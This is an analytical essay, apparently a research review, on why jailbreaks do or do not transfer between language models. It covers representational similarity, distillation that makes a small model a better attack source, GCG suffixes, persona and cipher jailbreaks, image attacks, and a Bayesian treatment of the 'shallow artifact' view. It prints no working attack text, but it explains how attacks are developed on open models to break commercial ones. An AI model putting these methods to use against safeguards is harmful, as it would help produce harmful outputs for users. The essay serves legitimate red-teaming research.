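| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Wedding plan |
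| Wedding plan | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Train booking | Wedding plan | Wedding plan |

The models agree on three links. The cake recipe has a different neighbour in each model, which adds two more links, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 even though the models agree on three of the four prompts. Real scores look low for the same reason. A similarity of 0.28 means that the two models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average, and 0.5 means they share about 67. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

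They used harmless prompts on purpose, so that the measure wouldn't depend on how each model refuses.

### Similar models share jailbreaks, and so do some dissimilar ones

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it jailbreaks the target, counting a target success score of 0.5 or more as a jailbreak. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

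Suppose three prompts worked on the target and had strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the source, while two failed and had strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The successful prompt was stronger in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. High similarity was therefore a good sign for an attacker, but a developer couldn't rely on low similarity for protection.

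Dissimilar models could share jailbreaks for at least two reasons. First, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs while using different internal representations. Any input that breaks one such network also breaks the other. Second, some of the 313 requests are probably easier to get answered than others on any model. These requests would score high on the source and succeed on the target even if the models shared no weakness, and the analysis doesn't subtract a no-attack baseline.

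The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. That would fit Huh and colleagues' "platonic representation hypothesis" that models trained on different data are converging on similar representations. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs. (The paper counts 380 pairs among all 20 models, but it averages the two directions of transfer, so there are 190 distinct values.) Four of the 15 pairs are from the same family. If those four are also the most similar, the trend could partly reflect family membership.

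Angell noted in the talk that models from the same family were more similar, presumably because developers train them on the same data or train one on another's output. He acknowledged that similarity might only be correlated with whatever causes transfer. The team also chose to measure similarity at 80% depth because that depth predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation look slightly stronger than it is.

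A listener at the talk made the more basic objection that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result, but he accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat share a pretrained model, but the IRIS suffixes worked far more often on Vicuna. Neither model was among the 20, so their similarity on this measure is unknown. Even if it were high, the AUROC might not reveal the difference in success rates, because it depends on the order of the prompts and not on how many succeed. A target that resists 99% of attacks can still have an AUROC near 1 if the few that work are the strongest ones on the source model.

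### Making one model more like another

To test whether similarity causes transfer or is only correlated with it, Angell and colleagues tried to change how similar models were. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's replies. Vicuna's developers did roughly this with ChatGPT.

The student was the source of the attack and the teacher was the intended target. The researchers trained each student on its teacher's replies to harmless instructions, so they never had to send the teacher anything harmful. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests because, as Angell explained, training on the harmless replies alone destroyed the student's safety training. They used three pairs, each with models from two different families: Llama 3.1 8B teaching Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B teaching Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B teaching Qwen2.5 14B.

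Similarity rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off. For the Gemma and Qwen pair it went from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 in 100. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one had almost no effect, perhaps because the two were already so similar.

The first test of whether transfer also rose used the same 10,329 fixed prompts. Among the prompts that were strong on the student, average success on the teacher increased during distillation for all three pairs, at every strength cutoff tested between 0.5 and 0.9.

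Training the student changed which prompts counted as strong jailbreaks. The teacher and the prompts themselves stayed the same, so Angell and colleagues can't be quite right to describe the prompts as becoming more effective on the teacher. For example, AIM, the Machiavellian persona from 2023, had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned from Llama's harmless replies, it began to refuse AIM as well. When a prompt like that drops off the list of strong jailbreaks, the average success of the remaining ones on Llama goes up.

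The fixed prompts show that the student became a better predictor of which jailbreaks would break the teacher. This would help an attacker who has many old jailbreaks but few chances to try them on the teacher. Oddly, Qwen gained some of Llama's resistance without seeing Llama refuse any harmful requests, though Angell saw this with just that one jailbreak and offered it only as a qualitative example.

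The other test is better evidence, because it used new attack text. The researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation and sent the resulting suffixes to the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled student transferred better for every pair and every cutoff. Angell describes the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, while the relative improvement for the larger ones approached or passed 50%.

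This shows that distillation causes transfer, at least for these three pairs, but similarity may not be the reason, because distillation changes more than the neighbour lists. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's unwanted traits from harmless training data. A student might also learn something about how its teacher refuses from such data, and the higher similarity on harmless prompts would then be a side effect. Training a student on a third model's replies would be a useful control. If suffixes optimized on that student also worked better against the original teacher, the cause would be the extra training rather than the similarity between student and teacher.

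The 2025 text claims that similarity "causally" improves transfer. The abstract of the later conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), claims a little more cautiously that distillation "systematically" increases it, which is closer to what the experiment tested.

This is fairly good support for the 2023 guess about Vicuna. Training a model on another model's ordinary replies can make it a better source of attacks on that other model, even when none of the replies concern safety. Nobody has shown this for a closed target with the same controls. All the teachers were open models, and the neighbour measure requires a model's activations, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how similar an open model is to GPT-5.

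### Suffixes, personas and ciphers

If transfer depends on shared representations, suffixes might depend on them more than personas do, since an optimizer fits the suffixes to one model. The 20-model study could have tested this, but only two of its 33 strategies are GCG suffixes, both reused from earlier work, and they account for 626 of its 10,329 prompts. The 2025 paper doesn't break down its results by type of attack.

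In the 2026 abstract, persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones, which disguise the request by changing its letters. Angell and colleagues conclude that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

I would expect a simpler cause for at least some of the cipher failures.

In the talk, Angell gives the example of a request with its vowels removed, which the model only partly understands and answers with useless general advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same trouble with Base64. Models with 500 million and 70 billion parameters must differ greatly in how well they read ciphers, so a cipher could fail to transfer between them even if it doesn't exploit a quirk of either model.

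"Persona-style" is also a broad label. In the talk, Angell applied it to PAIR's rewritten prompts and PAP's persuasive appeals, neither of which has to involve a character. AIM, which does use a character, worked very well on between three and six of the 20 models and was weak on the others. So the group as a whole can transfer well even if a particular persona doesn't.

The distillation experiment, by contrast, optimized new attacks only with GCG, so it shows that suffixes transfer better from a more similar source but not whether PAIR prompts would benefit as much. Running PAIR on the same students before and after distillation would answer that.

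### When the source is much smaller than the target

Angell and colleagues saw the largest gains from distillation with their largest models, and Angell thought the student's size was probably the reason. Three teacher-student pairs are too few to be sure, especially because the teachers also got larger. The effect of size matters a good deal because an attacker who wants to break a leading commercial model nearly always has to develop the attack on a smaller one.

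The most direct evidence comes from attacks that use images. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized a single image on Qwen2-VL 7B, a model that reads both pictures and text. They sent the image with many different harmful requests, along with an instruction to begin the reply in a set way. On five other open vision-language models, the average success rate on AdvBench requests rose from 6% without the attack to 52% with it. The attack was much less successful on commercial models.

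| Target model | No attack | Image optimized on Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 |

The rates appear to be based on about 50 requests, which would make the gain on GPT-5 a single request. The attack did worse than asking directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute these results to the gap in size, as they estimate that both models are at least ten times as large as the source model.

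Cui and colleagues have some evidence for this from a smaller experiment within the Qwen family. They optimized images on 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL and tested them on 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Transfer generally improved when the source model was larger or the target model was smaller. Still, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ from the three commercial models above them in more than size, including their safety training. The researchers also didn't have the resources to test a source model as large as the targets.

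Attacks also seem to transfer better when the model they were optimized on refuses harmful requests more firmly. Images optimized on LLaVA-v1.6, which answered 80% of one set of harmful requests without any attack, transferred less well than images from other sources. Optimizing against a model that rarely refuses reveals little about how to overcome refusal. The text suffixes that Ball and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since those optimized on Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller but more strongly aligned model, transferred better than those optimized on Qwen2.5 3B.

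Image results may not carry over to text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, another version of the 2025 study with the proof about networks, argues that the two kinds of input reach a model differently. Every model receives text as discrete tokens made from the same characters, but each model has its own projector, a component that converts images into that model's internal representation. A fitted image therefore behaves more like direct tampering with one model's activations. The 2025 study found that such tampering could jailbreak a language model but didn't transfer to others. It also found that attacks of this kind on image-reading models transferred only when the models' internal geometries were similar enough.

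Text attacks have transferred between models of very different sizes. The injections that Hofer and colleagues optimized on Qwen3-4B also worked on Qwen3-235B, but hardly at all on GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes an attack that worked on GPT-5. It uses LLaDA 8B, a small diffusion language model that can fill in a blank anywhere in a text, to write a prompt that would plausibly lead to a given harmful reply. These prompts succeeded on 53% of harmful goals, compared with 13% for the next best automated method, which tries many randomly altered copies of the request. The plain request would presumably have succeeded no more often than those copies, so most of the 53% is probably due to the attack.

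LLaDA generates prompts from what it learned about how text normally fits together, rather than by searching over another small model's gradients, which may be why its small size limited transfer less. For suffixes optimized on a single small model, that model's size and family probably both reduce transfer to the largest commercial models. No experiment has yet varied one while holding the other fixed across companies.

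## Does poor or fading transfer show that suffixes exploit shallow artifacts?

Suffixes tuned on one small open model mostly fail on the largest commercial models, and both suffixes and natural-language jailbreaks can stop working when a developer updates a model. For suffixes, a common explanation is that the optimizer found only a quirk of the model it ran on, not a real weakness in how models refuse requests.

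1. A suffix tuned on one model seldom works on another.
2. A suffix that exploited a weakness shared by both models would work on both.
3. So the suffix exploits a model-specific artifact, meaning a quirk of one model's weights, tokenizer or training.

The argument from fading is the same, except that a later version of the model replaces the second model. The first premise is roughly true, and most of the problems are with the second premise.

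### How often suffixes fail

Arditi and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on Qwen 1.8B Chat, each time for a different request, and found one suffix that worked well on a wide range of requests. They studied only that suffix, on only that model, because they had trouble finding suffixes that transferred to both new requests and new models.

The most thorough evidence comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which repeated the 2023 recipe with three sets of source models, made three suffixes per set, and measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the success rate of the plain request. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had preference training. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. The later journal version, by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), reports that transfer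 also failed with other recent attack methods.

Some of these suffixes barely worked on their own source models, though. Three that the researchers made on Llama 2 13B Chat alone added an average of only 4 points there. Of the three they made on the 7B and 13B models together, two got no harmful reply from either model. Suffixes that don't work anywhere can't show what working suffixes exploit, so a fair test of the first premise should leave them out.

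The 2024 paper denies only that most GCG runs find a suffix that works on most other models, not that transferable suffixes exist. Huang and colleagues likewise found that fewer than one in ten suffixes were good, but their best worked on 82% of requests to Mistral v0.2. The first premise therefore holds for typical suffixes, and any conclusion drawn from it can cover only those.

### Two meanings of "shallow"

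A "shallow" weakness can mean one peculiar to a single model, such as a token that only one tokenizer handles badly. It can also mean one close to the surface of safety training, such as the shortcut Qi and colleagues found in the first few tokens of a reply, which many models could share.

The word "artifact" blurs the two meanings. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosopher's account of attacks on image classifiers, compares the attacks to lens flares in photographs. A flare comes from the camera, not the scene, but any camera with a similar lens can produce one. Buckner adds that artifacts can be useful for prediction. A flare, for instance, is good evidence of a bright light near the edge of the picture.

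Transfer is evidence only about whether a weakness is specific to one model, so a suffix that works on ten models might still exploit a shallow weakness that involves only the first few tokens of a reply.

Fading is even harder to interpret, because a shallow weakness may be quick to repair. After Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat extra training, even a new GCG search succeeded on only 19.0% of AdvBench requests. An old suffix would probably do worse still after such an update, so it would fade even if every chat model had shared the weakness until one developer fixed it.

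### How a suffix can exploit a shared weakness and still fail

Suppose two models each comply with a request only if a suffix lowers the request's score along the refusal direction by at least 6 on some common scale. On the source model, a suffix lowers the score by 7, with 4 coming from an effect both models share and 3 from quirks of the source model. On the target model it lowers the score by only 4, so the target refuses. The suffix's measured success rate on the target is zero, even though more than half of its effect on the source came from a shared weakness.

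Nothing in the optimization favors the shared 4 over the peculiar 3, which is the overfitting that Zou and colleagues suspected in 2023.

If the target refuses more firmly and takes a push of 9 to jailbreak, the suffix fails even when all 7 carry over. Ball and colleagues may have seen this when suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A weakness that two models share is present in both, so the poor results from Qwen to Llama can't show that the two have nothing in common. Qwen's suffixes either exploited something else or pushed the right way but too weakly for Llama. The second explanation fits better with the finding that larger pushes went with more success within each model, although there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to check it directly.

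Developers can also block a suffix without removing the weakness it exploits. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of its main analysis because OpenAI might have patched them against such suffixes and outsiders don't know what filters and system prompts surround them. The perplexity filter in the *CASCADE* tests stopped nearly all the DSN suffixes on GPT-3.5 without any change to the model.

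A new search often succeeds where an old suffix fails. GCG run directly on Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 34.5% of HarmBench's standard requests, though the suffixes that Meade and colleagues transferred to that model added nothing. This doesn't prove that the models share a weakness, because each search could be exploiting quirks specific to its model. Testing whether separate searches exploit similar things would be more informative.

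*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has some evidence that they do. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers listed the most active features for suffixes from different source models and compared the lists using the same ratio that Angell and colleagues used for neighbours. The ratio averaged 0.36 between suffixes, meaning that two suffixes shared about half of their top features, and 0.09 between suffixes and random text, meaning that they shared about a sixth. Suffixes from the same model family overlapped more.

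But random text is a weak control. GCG strings tend to contain code fragments and rare tokens, so they might activate similar features for reasons unrelated to refusal. Suffixes that the same optimizer made for a harmless purpose would be a better control.

### What one failed transfer is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change somebody's mind about one suffix:

P(artifact | failure) = P(failure | artifact) × P(artifact) / P(failure)

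Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the suffix exploits an artifact of the source model or a weakness that the target shares. If it exploits an artifact, it will almost certainly fail on the target, with a probability of 0.98. If it exploits a shared weakness, it will still usually fail, because of overfitting, firmer refusals or filters, and she puts that probability at 0.85. (All of these numbers are invented.) Then

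P(artifact | failure) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.49 / 0.915 ≈ 0.54

The failure raised her probability of an artifact from 50% to 54%. A success would have changed it much more, lowering it to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.075), or about 12%. With these numbers, it takes about 14 independent failures to cancel out one success.

Most suffixes in a large batch may exploit a weakness that the source and target models share, even if most of them fail to transfer. Suppose suffixes that exploit the weakness fail on the target 85% of the time, and other suffixes fail 98% of the time. If 90% of the batch fail, and q is the fraction that exploit the weakness, then 0.85q + 0.98(1 − q) = 0.90, so q is about 0.62.

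The result depends almost entirely on the 0.85, which is the second premise expressed as a number. Someone who strongly believes that premise might use 0.10 instead, and a single failure would then raise the probability of an artifact to 91%.

Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Twenty independent failures would raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to about 94%, but twenty suffixes that fail on the same filtered chatbot may all have failed because of the filter, so she learns little more from them than from one.

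### Personas fail in the same way

The AIM persona worked well on GPT-4 in 2023 but failed on Claude v1.3 and, in the *CASCADE* tests, on GPT-4o. By the three-step argument, AIM must exploit an artifact of OpenAI's older models.

The researchers who ran those tests didn't draw that conclusion because they thought safety training against personas was the likely cause. They rejected the second premise, since a prompt can exploit a real conflict in a model's training and still fail on a model whose developer has trained against that prompt.

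This seems obvious for personas partly because people can read them. Anyone can see how AIM is meant to work and guess why a developer would target it. It is also easy to write a new persona and check whether the approach still works. For instance, Takemoto's newly reworded questions kept working on GPT-3.5 snapshots where the old hand-written prompts were becoming less effective.

When a suffix fails on a closed model, testing usually stops. Nobody can tell from reading a suffix why it should work, and outsiders can't rerun GCG on a closed model. Suffixes look more like artifacts than persona jailbreaks do partly because outsiders can find out less about them.

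It is still reasonable to start with different beliefs about suffixes and personas. A researcher who understands how personas work might give only a 10% chance that a persona jailbreak exploits an artifact. With the same failure probabilities as before, a failed transfer raises that to 11%. If she ends up at 54% for a suffix, nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from her starting beliefs.

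The table shows results for both kinds of jailbreak when the attacker reuses a text and when the attacker reruns the method.

| What the attacker carries over | Suffixes | Semantic jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, another model | Huang and colleagues: from Llama 3 to GPT-4o, 2% with plain GCG and 22% with the IRIS loss | Wei and colleagues: AIM, 75% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude v1.3 |
| Same text, later version | Mazeika and colleagues: 29 points above the plain request on GPT-3.5 of June 2023, 21 points above in November | Mazeika and colleagues: hand-written prompts, 9 points above and then 32 below on the same two versions |
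| Method rerun, another model | Mazeika and colleagues: GCG, 56% on Orca 2 7B and 34.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat | *CASCADE*: TAP, 25 points above the plain request on GPT-4o and 8 above on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Method rerun, later version | Chu and colleagues: GCG, 25 points above the plain question on Llama 2 7B and 9 above on Llama 3.1 8B | Chu and colleagues: PAIR, 17 points above and then 2 above on the same two models |

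The rows aren't comparable because the studies used different requests and judges, but both kinds of attack weaken in at least one row. Only the last two rows show whether a weakness remains, and their suffix results all come from open models.

The two kinds of attack are still not equal, since no fixed gibberish suffix worked nearly as well on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the disguised task SequentialBreak.

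### Features that are real but fragile

Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. Buckner recounts that these examples often fooled other models too, and even produced the same wrong label, although researchers had first expected each one to work only on the model it was made for. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on this debate, uses the finding to argue against the artifact view, because independent quirks are unlikely to lead different systems into the same mistake. This inference is better than the artifact argument for the reason given in the Bayes example, where one success outweighed many failures.

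Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With a correct label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to the input:

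average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ ≥ 0

In a classifier that separates cats from dogs, a detector for ear shape might score 0.6 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, while a detector for some faint texture in the fur might score 0.8 and −0.7 (these numbers are also invented). Training for accuracy alone favours the texture, which predicts better on ordinary photographs, and an attacker can then reverse it with a change nobody would see. If the texture does distinguish cats from dogs, other models trained on similar photographs will probably learn it too, and the same change will fool them.

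To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled them with that class. Nearly the whole set looked mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new classifier trained on this set got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information about real objects. They also trained five other network designs on a similar set, and the original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from it.

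Several responses disputed how far this goes.

- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that are only flaws of one classifier and reflect nothing in the data.
- Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that in one experiment at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy could come from faint traces of ordinary, robust features.
- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. He argued that the result of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from a model's errors.

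Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They also report that Nakkiran's examples, which did not transfer, were useless for training a good classifier. In that case, the examples that failed to transfer also exploited nothing general. But they were designed not to transfer, unlike a GCG suffix that happens to fail.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made the objection that matters most for language models. They trained networks on the fragile features alone, using four training methods, and divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.31 for fragile features and 0.79 for robust ones. Adversarial examples made under one training method also hardly transferred to networks trained by another. They conclude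 that fragile features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method.

Nearly all chat models learn by the same broad method, next-token prediction followed by safety training. If suffixes exploit shortcuts of the kind Li and colleagues describe, many chat models could share those shortcuts, even though they are shallow. Such shortcuts might also explain why suffixes often fail to transfer from models trained on example conversations to models trained on raters' preferences, but they don't explain why suffixes also failed to transfer between preference-trained models.

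In a parallel to the lopsided transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that image classifiers trained to resist attacks were better sources of transferable adversarial examples than ordinary ones. This is plausibly because an attack on a model with fewer easily exploited quirks has to rely on something that other models also have.

### Do suffixes carry meaning?

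If suffixes exploit fragile features, a gibberish suffix might be meaningful to a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that an optimized trigger lay closest to the text it had been optimized to produce, and to other text with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that the model may respond to the trigger as though it were meaningful text, but leaves transfer between models as an open problem.

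Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested the idea by making suffixes from harmless data. They collected ordinary requests answered with either poems or point-by-point lists, and for each style they optimized a suffix that made a model answer that way. They then added each suffix to 520 harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, the poem suffix produced harmful replies to 66.8% of them and the list suffix to 88.3%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the list suffix worked on 67.8% and the poem suffix on none.

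The poem results cast some doubt on the second premise. Both models had learned the feature, since the suffixes made Llama 2 answer harmless requests in verse 87% of the time and Mistral 74% of the time. But writing in verse overrode refusal only in Mistral, so two models can share the feature that a suffix triggers even when the attack works on only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues also extracted suffixes from harmful data and checked whether they gave harmless answers a recognizable style. Some did, making the model repeat itself or answer as if every question were about basic programming, but the researchers couldn't recognize a style in others. They made and tested each suffix on the same model, so these experiments show that a suffix can trigger a general feature but not that it will transfer to another model. Their strongest suffixes were lists of numbers fed directly into the model,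 which an attacker can't send to a closed service.

### The best case for the artifact view

The search itself makes a much better case for model-specific artifacts than the three-step argument does. A suffix of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible values, and GCG needs to find only one that works on the source model. Its loss doesn't reward a suffix for working on other models. With so many candidates, working suffixes that depend on details of the source model probably far outnumber those that don't.

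The results on Llama 2 Chat are the strongest evidence. The 7B and 13B models have the same developer and tokenizer and nearly the same training. Both are open, so a hidden filter or secret patch can't explain a failure to transfer. These two models should share weaknesses if any two do, yet suffixes optimized on one failed on the other. Lin and colleagues also tested this pair and found that a suffix from the 7B model lost nearly half of its influence on the 13B model.

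This also changes the Bayes calculation. If filters and patches can't cause failures, a suffix that exploits a shared weakness should fail less often, perhaps with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.85. Five independent failures between such similar models would then raise the probability that the suffix exploits an artifact from 50% to 92%.

An optimizer can find strings whose effect is specific to one model. *TRAP* (2024) uses suffixes to identify a model by its replies. It optimizes them on a Llama 7B chat model so that the model answers with a preset number, such as 162. This works as a fingerprint only if other models rarely give the same number. But making a model produce one arbitrary number is a more demanding goal than stopping it from refusing, so these suffixes may have to rely more on quirks than jailbreak suffixes do.

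This evidence makes it likely that a typical suffix, tuned by plain GCG on one model for one request, gets much of its effect from that model's quirks. But even for these suffixes, the evidence isn't conclusive. Suffixes tuned on the 13B model hardly worked on that model, so their failure on the 7B model is weak evidence. Llama 2 Chat also resisted hand-written jailbreaks almost completely.

The case for shallow artifacts is weaker for suffixes in general. Huang and colleagues replaced GCG's loss with the IRIS loss and changed nothing else, and fixed suffixes from Llama 3 then worked much more often on GPT-4o. In distillation tests by Angell and colleagues, suffixes transferred better after the source model had learned to imitate the target's harmless replies. If those suffixes had exploited only quirks of the source model, this training shouldn't have helped.

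Angell and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that jailbreaks in general are "systematic exploits of shared representation spaces". Their version of GCG optimized suffixes to produce the reply that the source model gave after they removed its refusal direction, rather than a stock affirmative opening, and these suffixes may transfer better than ordinary ones.

Even if a suffix exploits only a quirk of one model, that is little reason to think other models are safe, because they may have their own quirks. Attackers don't always need gradients to look for these quirks, as Chu and colleagues found when they ran LAA, the template with a randomly searched suffix, directly on GPT-4. In 2026, an automated search with only black-box access also succeeded against deployed safety classifiers.
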